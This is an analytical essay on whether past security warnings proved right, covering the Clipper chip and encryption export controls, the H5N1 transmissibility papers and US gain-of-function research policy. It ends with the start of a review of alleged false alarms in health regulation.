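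Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way round this in 1994 while experimenting with a related device supplied by the NSA. A chip would not decrypt a call until the other phone had sent a valid access field. But the receiving chip did not have the other chip's secret key, so it could not check whether the encrypted copy of the session key in the field was genuine. It could only verify a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data. Such a checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a computer trying random access fields would find one that passed after about that many attempts on average. The phones would then work normally, but the police would find nothing useful in the field.

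The New York Times put the discovery on its front page. The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that Clipper still met its basic aim of giving users very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps. NIST had a point, because nobody ever found a flaw that exposed Clipper users' calls to eavesdroppers, as *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) notes. And a criminal willing to tamper with a Clipper phone could more easily have used other encryption. But the main objection to Clipper was that criminals could do exactly this, since Clipper was voluntary.

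### How the restrictions ended

In a classified 1992 report, the FBI argued for prohibiting any cryptography that the police could not decrypt in real time. But by June 1993, a software trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on sale, against 133 American ones. Philip Zimmermann's free program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) had also spread around the world over the internet. With these alternatives available, officials needed a stronger case to justify restricting American products.

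In 1996 the National Research Council reported on encryption policy at Congress's request. Critics of Clipper had expected its committee to side with the government, because many members had worked in intelligence or law enforcement. Most of the committee also received classified briefings. It still concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It opposed any ban on domestic use and recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. This conclusion deserved more weight than a petition from software companies, because the committee's members had seen some of the secret evidence and had little obvious reason to oppose the agencies.

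The Clinton administration tried to save key escrow by letting private companies hold the keys. In October 1996 it offered to allow exports of 56-bit encryption products for two years if their makers promised to develop ways for officials to recover keys. More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to work on key recovery, but most other governments declined to back the idea. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove virtually all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products, whatever the key length (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History*, 2015).

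Accounts differ on why the government retreated. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed anyway, because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper needed expensive hardware. Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed about a dozen people involved, give most weight to the industry's warning that foreign customers would refuse to buy products the US government could decrypt. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at this argument. If Baker is right, the government changed course largely because of an untested forecast by companies with money at stake. Its retreat would then be weak evidence against its original warning, though the decision to retreat could still have been right.

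### The warning at its strongest

The FBI predicted in a 1992 report that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who advised the FBI, made the most careful public case. Most cryptographers believed that nobody could guarantee police access without weakening everyone's security, so she was in a minority in her field.

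Denning agreed that encryption helped to prevent crimes such as espionage and fraud. But in a 1994 article, now in Elon University's archive of early internet predictions, she warned that its widespread use could seriously jeopardise law enforcement and public safety. Courts had long been able to authorise the police to search a house or tap a phone, but strong encryption could put evidence out of reach even when the police had good reason to search. And once millions of people had unbreakable software, no government could take it back, which was a reason to build in access early.

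Denning also answered the objection that criminals would avoid a voluntary scheme. In a passage that Elon University quotes, she suggested that they might choose escrowed products because these would be easier to find and would let them communicate with everyone else. According to Elon University, she thought the danger that somebody would steal or misuse the keys would be "negligible".

### Denning's survey of criminal cases

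The administration said that criminals were already using encryption, but would not list the investigations that encryption had obstructed. In 1997 Denning and William Baugh, a vice-president at a defence contractor, looked for such cases. From late February they sent questionnaires to investigators and computer forensics specialists, and also collected cases from the FBI and news reports.

Denning and Baugh (1997), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, reported that encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about. Suspects often handed over the key, and the police guessed passwords or used other evidence. Police in Japan read the files of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, after finding the key on a floppy disk. One company that recovered data for the police succeeded with 80–85% of common commercial programs.

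Encryption had derailed investigations into two thefts of intellectual property and one case of counterfeiting. The FBI's director said it had also frustrated 5 wiretaps in 1995 and 12 in 1996. In the most disturbing case, an 11-year-old boy had killed himself after being sexually abused. The police believed his electronic organiser might identify the abuser, but had been unable to decrypt it for more than a year and a half.

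The FBI's forensics team estimated that it had encountered encryption in 5–6% of about 2,000 computer examinations in 1996. Denning and Baugh calculated from this that there were 250 to 500 such cases a year in the United States, and they expected the number to grow by 50–100% annually. The survey depended on who chose to answer, and it left out national security cases because the data were classified.

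That July, Garfinkel reported in the San Jose Mercury News (*Encryption expert revises views*, 1997) that Denning was backing away from her support for controls. "If anything, I am in a greater state of questioning," she said. Yet a month earlier, Denning had insisted in her *Declaration on Encryption Policy* (1997) that her position had not changed. She still favoured voluntary key recovery, but said that criminals' current use of encryption did not justify making key recovery mandatory. In September, Denning and Baugh told the Senate that police were "at the leading edge of what could become a serious threat".

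So Denning seems to have lowered her estimate of the present harm but kept her forecast of later harm, which was a sensible response to what she had found. The survey took about five months, and the government could have commissioned something similar before it announced Clipper.

### What the wiretap counts show

For years after the export rules ended, official figures made the warning look badly exaggerated. American courts publish an annual count of wiretaps in criminal cases, including how many encountered encryption. Blaze pointed out that only six did in 2010, and that encryption did not stop police from recovering evidence in any of them. The 2015 figures were nearly as low, according to The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016), but more recent figures are very different.

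| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Not deciphered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 (0.2%) | 0 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 (0.3%) | 4 or more |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 (26%) | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 (30%) | 486 |

In 2025, investigators failed to decipher the messages in 93% of the wiretaps in which they encountered encryption, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The true share of wiretaps affected may be above 30%, because prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the 1,735. The figures for 2024 come from the report's previous edition.

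Denning warned about what would happen if encryption came into widespread use, and for a long time it did not. According to Monteiro, only 40% of internet traffic used the standard form of web encryption in 2016, and 80% in 2019. Apple, Google and WhatsApp announced strong encryption by default in late 2014. The low counts before then showed that the harm had not yet arrived, but they were a poor test of the forecast, so commentators who declared the warning refuted in 2011 or 2015 did so too early.

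The recent counts do not prove that the police are losing, either. A wiretap with some unreadable messages may also capture ordinary calls, and the report does not give the number of investigations that failed. Arrests from wiretap investigations rose by 3% in 2025, even though the number of wiretaps fell by 24%. But police who expect encryption may not bother to request a wiretap, and those cases are not counted. The annual number of wiretaps has fallen by 58% since 2015, but for many reasons. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the latest figures, shows a steep drop in federal wiretaps, much of it because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog the year before.

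In 1997 Denning and Baugh asked for data on whether investigators broke the encryption, whether they solved the case anyway, and what it cost them. The annual report still includes data only on the first.

For months the FBI said that encryption had locked it out of 7,775 phones in the 2017 fiscal year, and its director, Christopher Wray, was still using the number in January 2018. Meyer (2018) reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI said it had combined three databases and counted some phones more than once, according to WLRN (2018). Even 1,000 locked phones is a real problem, but the agency had exaggerated the number by a factor of about four to eight, which helped its case, and had apparently not checked the total while it was asking for new powers.

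### Evidence that the counts leave out

Child-abuse investigations provide a stronger argument for the warning than wiretaps do. A company that can read its users' files can compare them with a list of known abuse images. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) describes how this is usually done. Software turns each picture into a short code, designed to stay the same if someone crops or brightens the picture slightly, and looks for a match in a database. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient have the keys, so the company's servers cannot make this comparison. Many investigations begin with a report from a company. Without one, the police may never learn of the case, and it will not appear in any count of blocked wiretaps or locked phones.

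Encrypted criminal networks also show that the threat was real. EncroChat and Sky ECC sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and many of their customers were drug traffickers. European police broke into EncroChat in 2020 and Sky ECC in 2021, read messages about drug shipments and planned violence, and made thousands of arrests. But they did so without key escrow, and people who bought special phones to avoid the police would hardly have chosen one with a Clipper chip.

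Hacking is one of the main reasons that encryption has done less damage to investigations than the FBI feared. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino in 2015, the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock an attacker's iPhone, then dropped the case when it found another way in. Preneel says that this cost $900,000 and that the phone contained almost nothing useful. A former NSA director said in 2015, "we mastered the problem we created by the lack of the Clipper Chip", and mentioned metadata (the records of who contacts whom) and bulk collection.

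These methods also do harm. Bulk collection affects people whom nobody suspects of anything, and hacking gives governments a reason to keep quiet about software flaws that criminals could also exploit. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, many experts came to suspect that the agency had planted a weakness in a widely used security standard. Leaving encryption free therefore did some of its harm through more intrusive surveillance, and a count of unsolved crimes would not include that harm.

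### Security arguments on both sides

Both sides of the dispute made security arguments. Opponents of the restrictions cared about privacy, but they also warned that the restrictions would help criminals and spies. In 1996 the National Research Council argued that encryption reduced economic espionage and protected critical networks. A year later a group of leading cryptographers warned that a system for storing everybody's keys would be enormously complex and beyond the field's experience. A database of keys would be a very attractive target for thieves.

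Some of this harm appeared long after the restrictions had ended. In 2015 researchers announced two weaknesses, FREAK and Logjam, that they traced to the export rules of the 1990s. Many websites and browsers still accepted the short "export-grade" keys so that they would work with old software. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could trick both ends into using a key short enough to break. It is not clear how often anyone had exploited the flaws, but users were exposed to them 15 years after the policy had ended, and nobody in the 1990s had counted that risk among the policy's harms.

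In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into several US telecoms networks. A 1994 law requires telecoms companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, and the hackers reached systems used for this. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. The intrusion shows that a foreign state can get into a system built for lawful access, which makes Denning's word "negligible" look overconfident. It does not show what would have happened to Clipper, because a wiretap system is not a store of encryption keys and the hackers also got into other parts of the networks.

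### Which claim failed?

| Prediction | Made by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread encryption could seriously jeopardise law enforcement | Denning | Partly right about wiretaps since encryption became the default, unproven for public safety as a whole |
| Criminals could choose escrowed products because they are easier to find | Denning | Wrong: hardly anyone adopted them |
| The risk from stolen or misused escrow keys will be negligible | Denning | Untested, but probably too optimistic |
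| Encryption built into popular products will matter more than programs people install themselves | Denning and Baugh | Right |
| Police will recover less data as companies improve their encryption | Denning and Baugh | Right about wiretaps |
| Foreign customers will refuse products with key escrow | Software companies | Mostly untested |

The officials were right that criminals wanted encryption and would use it. Their claim that freeing commercial encryption products would help criminals has become more persuasive with time. In the 1990s determined criminals could already get PGP, so freeing commercial products helped them little. It helped careless criminals much more, because they use whatever comes with their phones. Denning and Baugh understood this in 1997, and it was probably their best forecast.

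The officials were wrong about the remedy. Clipper did not reach the criminals it was aimed at, and making it compulsory would have required banning software that was already available free around the world. The export limits also gave ordinary users weaker protection. By 1996, officials had the count of foreign encryption products and the National Research Council's findings, so keeping the 40-bit limit on everyday commercial software looks like an overreaction even given what they knew at the time.

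One possible exception is that, if the export rules delayed strong commercial encryption by several years, they may have preserved some valuable foreign intelligence. The NSA worried less about PGP than about strong encryption in large companies' products, and Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. Outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence the rules preserved, because the evidence is secret.

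### The dispute in 2026

The British government has revived the argument for access by secretly ordering Apple to retain access to users' online backups. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature, keeps the keys to those backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read them even if a court tells it to. In February 2025, Apple responded to the order by withdrawing the feature from British users. After American pressure, the Home Office replaced its demand with one that covered only users in the UK, and Apple has challenged that too, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*.

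On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the order existed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the tribunal has not yet decided whether the order is lawful and plans to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government says that judges can already authorise searches of homes, cars and parcels, and that it only wants Apple to keep an ability it has long had.

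The usual reply is that criminals will switch to another service, and the sellers of EncroChat phones found plenty who would. But in 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, argued that most would not simply switch, which is close to Denning and Baugh's point about popular products. The answer probably depends on how careful the criminal is. The government could help settle this by publishing how many investigations the feature had blocked and how those investigations ended. Instead it refused for almost two years to confirm that the order existed, although this was already more or less an open secret, as the security expert Schneier (2026) remarked in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*. Apple's response also affected every British user who wanted the extra protection, including those with good reason to fear hackers.

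The European Union has been arguing since 2022 about a law against child sexual abuse material. An early version could have required *client-side scanning*, in which software on a phone examines pictures before encrypting them. By February 2026 negotiators had removed the language that made scanning compulsory, though critics feared other clauses could bring it back. Separately, the European Commission promised a plan in 2026 for technologies that would give police lawful access to encrypted data.

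Scanning would reach its targets better than Clipper did, because it would be built into popular products. But it would also examine everyone else's pictures. Preneel presents an estimate for NeuralHash, a matching system that Apple designed and then abandoned. If each EU citizen took 597 selfies a year and the authorities investigated anyone after a single match, the system would falsely report 406 million people in the first year. Requiring ten matches would reduce this to 69,000. Requiring even more would further reduce false reports, but would miss more offenders who share only a few images.

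Other researchers are trying to design access that would not weaken security for everyone. Monteiro describes a proposal by the computer scientist Stefan Savage in which a phone would store its own recovery key. To use the key, the police would have to hold the phone for a set period and get the manufacturer's cooperation. The phone would then display a notice that someone had tried to unlock it. These conditions would make secret or mass surveillance much harder.

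Small mistakes in such designs can be serious. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed a scheme in which the police would send the manufacturer a code displayed by a seized phone and receive an unlocking code in return. The researcher Eran Tromer quickly saw that a criminal could let the police seize a fake phone that displayed the code from a victim's stolen one. When the police entered the unlocking code, the fake phone would send it to the criminal. The manufacturer would also have to use its most sensitive keys every day to answer police requests, so more employees would have access to the keys and there would be more opportunities to steal them.

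Monteiro points out that nobody has proved a safe access system impossible, and that if someone built one, people who oppose access only because it is insecure would have no objection left. But many opponents of access also opposed Apple's scanning plan for reasons that better engineering would not remove. If a safe system existed, they would have to argue openly that people are entitled to some communications the state cannot read, even with a warrant and even if this lets some criminals escape.

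## Were those who wanted to withhold biological results right?

Nobody can take back a published scientific method, just as nobody could take back the free encryption software of the 1990s. Scientists still normally publish their methods in full, because other researchers need the details to check the work and build on it. When the US government restricted risky research, it traditionally either classified the work or regulated who could hold certain microbes and toxins, according to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

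In September 1985 the Reagan administration made this custom official policy for federally funded research. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), or *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. The White House acknowledged in a statement (Reagan Library, 1985) that many people feared efforts to keep technology from adversaries would also restrain open scientific exchange. The directive therefore said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify them where national security required control. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive after the September 2001 attacks.

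Officials thus had two main options: to let a result be published or to make it secret. Tu, in *Between Publishing and Perishing*, notes that the directive implicitly discouraged anything in between, though it left other laws in force, including export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early critique, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

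### Two papers that appeared in full

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally produced an unusually deadly strain of mousepox that could kill even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so the result raised fears that someone could make a human disease that vaccines would not stop. The United States then had no board to advise on such papers, and the journal published the research in full.

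Later that year, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Congress then asked the National Academies how to handle dual-use research. In 2004 their panel listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective, and called for a national advisory board. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first met in 2005, with members from biology, medicine, law and national security.

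The board's first case concerned scientists who had recreated the 1918 influenza virus, which killed millions of people. The board unanimously recommended full publication. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later chaired the board, told Nature in 2012 that he wished it had had more time to deliberate, because the decision would have influenced later policy. Scientific American reprinted Nature's account as *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

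### The advice of November 2011

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but is often fatal when it does. By April 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded 602 human cases, about 60% of them fatal. The main fear was that the virus would evolve to spread easily between people. In 2006 a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, called for studies of how this might happen. The NIH then funded projects led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that it had paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface".

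Both teams produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza much as people do. Until then, nobody had been sure that H5N1 could acquire this ability in any mammal. In October 2011 the government sent the two unpublished papers to the advisory board. After more than five weeks of review, the board unanimously recommended a restriction for the first time. On 21 November it advised the journals, Nature and Science, to publish the general conclusions without the methods and key data, which would go only to approved scientists and health officials.

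Several members came to this view reluctantly. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, was at first "very uncomfortable" with removing information because he thought it could lead to more and more censorship. After seeing the data and the expert analysis, he concluded that the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher who supported the research itself, stressed that publication could not be undone.

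The members explained their reasoning in a joint article in January 2012, which the National Academies reprinted. They argued that the world needed to know H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but that most of the danger lay in the details. Publishing the finding without the details therefore seemed to keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk.

Scientists whose careers depend on publishing had little to gain from this advice to withhold results, so it was better evidence than the same warning from a security agency. It did not amount to 22 independent warnings, though, because the members had read the same analysis and discussed it with each other for weeks.

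### Why selected readers could not have the details

The government accepted the advice in December and looked for a way to share the details securely, but did not find one. Keim said everyone disliked the plan, including the officials who "couldn't figure out how to do it".

Some of the obstacles were legal. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to set up a system quickly. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as a controlled export, although it normally exempted fundamental research. Fouchier needed a licence to publish the work or even to discuss it with foreigners, and could have faced up to six years in prison for doing either without one. He at first said he would ignore the requirement, but later applied for the licence and got it.

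Diplomacy was another obstacle to withholding the results. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had supplied samples of the virus to foreign laboratories. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's members had agreed on rules for sharing viruses and the benefits of research on them. Some of the supplying countries now feared that researchers would withhold the results from them. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who represented the public on the board, notes in *H5N1* that they were concerned about the precedent.

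The 22 invited participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012 raised more practical questions. Somebody would have to decide who had a legitimate need for the details, send them securely to laboratories across the world and keep them confidential afterwards. They also thought knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the journals had removed, because the methods were not new. They concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers and preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

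Tu adds that vetting might not have stopped the most capable attackers. The FBI identified the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters as Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax in US government laboratories for decades. Someone in his position could have claimed a legitimate need to see the H5N1 details. This is a serious weakness, but vetting would still have kept the details from the far larger number of people without such a position.

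### The votes of March 2012

The government asked the board to reconsider on 29 and 30 March. By then the authors had revised their papers and explained that the viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets, which some readers had not understood. The board also received a classified security briefing and new unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature. But it could no longer choose selective sharing, as it had in November. Imperiale (2012), a virologist on the board, writes that the NIH had said this was unworkable, so the members had to decide for or against full publication.

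All 18 voting members present supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, which described a less dangerous virus. They supported publishing Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, after some scientific clarifications.

The majority judged that nobody could use the revised papers to cause harm in the near future, because the viruses described in them did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be keeping useful information to itself.

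The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about both the danger and the benefits. They thought that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus, and that his virus appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain it came from. They also doubted that publishing it would soon improve surveillance much. The virus might evolve differently in nature, and officials who focused on the laboratory results could then miss the changes that mattered. The existing surveillance system was also too weak to detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

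Some dissenters also objected to the process. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said he had not had enough time to assess new data that no other scientists had reviewed. Osterholm complained in a leaked letter that the NIH had arranged one-sided presentations, a charge the board's director denied. The NIH had funded the research, ran the board and paid for some of its members' work. Imperiale voted for publication and said he had followed his conscience, but admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the studies, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

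It is hard to tell how much these pressures affected the vote. Six members voted against the funder's apparent preference, so dissent was possible. The Geneva meeting deserves less weight than the board, because most of the people there were influenza researchers with similar training and a shared interest in being able to publish such work. By March the board could no longer vote for its original plan, which Keim and several others still preferred. The 12 votes are therefore weak evidence that the board had been wrong in November.

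### Could an attacker have used the papers?

*Restricted science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014), by two biodefence researchers, argues that the board never properly examined this question. Published papers leave out much of what makes an experiment work, including the practical skill that scientists acquire over years and cannot easily put into words. One researcher spent six years in a New York virology laboratory but could not repeat his work after returning to Belgium. Governments with weapons programmes have also needed large teams, and often many years, to turn a laboratory result into a weapon.

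They also cite a drug company that could not reproduce 89% of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. That is weaker evidence, because some of those findings may have been false. The central H5N1 result was probably true, since two teams had reached similar conclusions by different methods. The need for skill protects the public from amateurs much more than from a hostile state or a trained insider.

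Still, their criticism of the board seems fair. The board interviewed the lead authors and outside influenza experts, but not the people who had done the laboratory work. Some important information about how difficult the work was emerged only after the board had given its advice. A few more interviews would have taken little time. The board could also have given the shortened papers to several virologists and asked them to work out what was missing. If all of them had done so within a day, redaction would have offered little protection, and if none had, the Geneva participants' main technical objection would have been wrong.

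Some experts thought any control on publication came too late. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta before the board saw the paper, and other scientists already knew about the methods. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University called publication controls "utterly futile", but he wanted to stop the research altogether rather than defend openness.

### What 14 quiet years show

Both papers had appeared by July 2012, and there is no publicly known case of anyone using them to cause harm. This is only slightly reassuring. Suppose that in 2012 an official thought it equally likely that publication had added a 1% yearly chance of deliberate misuse and that it had added none. The chance of 14 years without misuse was 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%, if the 1% figure was right, and 100% if publication had added no risk. The official's belief in the 1% risk should therefore fall from 50% to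 0.87 / (0.87 + 1), or about 46%. It would take almost 220 years without misuse to bring it down to 10%.

Years without an attack are much better evidence against a large risk than against a small one. If the chance of an attack were 10% a year, there would be only a 23% chance of 14 years without one, so the official's belief in a risk that large should fall from 50% to about 19%. Anyone who expected an attack within a few years should have changed their mind by now, but a dissenter who feared a rare catastrophe has little reason to.

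The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 does little to change this. Some American lawmakers say the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. A leak would strengthen the case for controlling dangerous experiments, but it would not show that anyone had misused a published paper.

### Did the promised benefits arrive?

Health officials made some use of the findings. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew on this kind of research to produce an inventory of genetic changes for laboratories to look for in H5N1 samples. When the virus infects a new species, scientists now routinely check its genes for signs of adaptation to mammals.

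But knowing which changes to look for is useful only if somebody collects samples in time. H5N1 had probably been spreading among American dairy cattle for several months before officials identified it there in March 2024. The delay supports the dissenters' warning about weak surveillance. It is also hard to credit the two papers with any particular vaccine, because vaccine makers mainly try to match circulating strains. The papers therefore seem to have modestly helped surveillance, but their benefits for vaccines remain unproven.

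Even a modest benefit could have justified publication if the added risk was small enough. Suppose a natural H5N1 pandemic has a 1% chance each year and would kill 10 million people, and that the published details would save 1% of those lives. Publication would then save an average of 1,000 lives a year. That gain would be cancelled if publication raised the yearly probability of an equally deadly deliberate pandemic by 0.01 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show why the experts could not settle the matter. The decision could depend on a risk that small, and 14 years without such a pandemic can barely test for a risk a hundred times larger.

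The case for a delay was much stronger than the case for permanent secrecy. Between November 2011 and the following spring, the board learned that one virus was less dangerous than the other and that neither was as lethal to ferrets as some had thought. The caution of its first recommendation was justified, given the possible scale of the harm and how little was lost by waiting a few months. Whether the six dissenters were right to oppose publishing Fouchier's paper at all is still unknown.

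The worst mistakes came earlier. In 2007 the board had recommended that the government identify risky projects at the start and develop ways to restrict the publication of sensitive results. Scientists resisted the extra work, and the advice had little effect. If the government had followed it, the NIH could have discussed changes to the experiments before paying for them, and the board might have had a working system for sharing the details in 2012.

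### From publication to funding

Since 2012 the US government has mostly tried to control which experiments it funds. Its measures cover dual-use research in general and *gain-of-function* research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use policy | Agencies review the work they fund on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of risky result |
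| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stops new funding for some gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | Health department framework | The pause ends, and the department reviews proposals that could create more dangerous pandemic pathogens |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One set of rules covers dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | The president orders a halt to federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research and a replacement for the 2024 policy |
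| July 2026 | New policy | The government bans federal funding for such research and requires independent review of borderline projects |

The 2012 policy still allowed officials to ask for voluntary redaction, classify a project or end its funding. Keim objected mainly that the policy did not require review by people with no stake in the research. Imperiale thought a list of pathogens was the wrong tool because it ignored less deadly microbes that someone could misuse and did not distinguish weakened strains from dangerous ones.

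The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) responds to both complaints. It replaces the list with a general definition. Research is "dangerous" if it has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as making a microbe more transmissible, and could have serious consequences for society. If a project might meet the definition, a single review body must first advise whether it does, and the body's members must have no conflicts of interest. Ehrlich had wanted a commission separate from any federal department, but the agencies that fund research will set up the new body.

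A drawback of the general definition is that researchers may avoid useful work anywhere near the boundary, because a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, the American microbiologists' society, said the policy defined the prohibited categories broadly and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. ASM represents the researchers who would lose money, so its objection deserves somewhat less weight. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) provides stronger evidence, reporting that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion.

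The policy hardly touches publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous research, but leaves the decision to them. According to the health department's official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the policy is not meant to impede scientists from publishing. The policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even using software to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a group of officials will monitor this area instead.

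Pauses have proved easier to start than to end. The one announced in 2014 lasted about three years. After the order of May 2025, the NIH ended its support for some foreign projects and suspended other gain-of-function work until a new policy was ready, according to a notice summarised by the University of Maine. The policy came 14 months later, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the review body and detailed guidance were in place, which were due by 18 October and 17 November 2026 respectively. A long pause may be justified for the most dangerous experiments, but it also delays projects that a reviewer might clear in a week.

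Another limit of funding controls is that scientists can find other money. Fouchier's team published a follow-up study in 2014 and noted that the NIH had not paid for it. The 2026 policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, but a ban covering them would need further action, probably including a new law.

### Vetted readers in 2025

In October 2025 the journal Science published a paper under roughly the arrangement the board had wanted in 2011. The paper concerned the software that many companies making DNA to order use to check orders against databases of dangerous genes. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues, led by Microsoft researchers, showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that this software often failed to recognise the genes for them. The team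 worked entirely on computers. They warned the software's developers first and helped to improve it. The improved versions caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work.

The journal published the main findings openly but not the most sensitive data and code. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds these and checks who applicants are and why they want access before sharing anything. (AI developers do something similar when they release a new model to selected users first.)

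This solves some of the problems that defeated the plan in 2012. An independent organisation decides who has a legitimate need, so no government has to classify the work or choose the readers. The system was also in place before publication, whereas in 2012 officials were still trying to devise one when two papers were ready to publish. The developers had already improved their software by the time the paper appeared, so much of the practical benefit did not depend on sharing the data widely.

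The case was also easier than H5N1. A fairly small group of software developers and researchers most needed the details, and no country had supplied a virus in return for a share of the results. After a new influenza finding, health laboratories in dozens of countries might need access within days, and some of their governments would object to asking a private organisation for it. Vetting is no better at stopping a trusted insider than it was in 2012.

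Screening DNA orders offers some protection even when dangerous papers are public, because someone who has read one may still need to buy the DNA. In June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from obtaining biological weapons. If they are right, the need for practical skill, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye relied on in 2014, will offer less protection than it did then, including against the misuse of papers published long ago.

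## What set the sound warnings apart, and how common are false alarms?

People remember the disputes over trade with China, satellites, Huawei, encryption and H5N1 because each warning was serious enough to start a long argument. An official who wants to know how often such warnings are wrong needs a wider sample, including warnings that came to nothing. Nobody seems to have assembled such a sample for security, but researchers have tried for health and the environment.

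### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often claim that it leads governments to regulate risks that do not exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of publications.

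The researchers accepted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk was not there. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and then for journal articles. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later account by two of the researchers, Hansen and Tickner, lists all 88 verdicts.

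| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Avoiding the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

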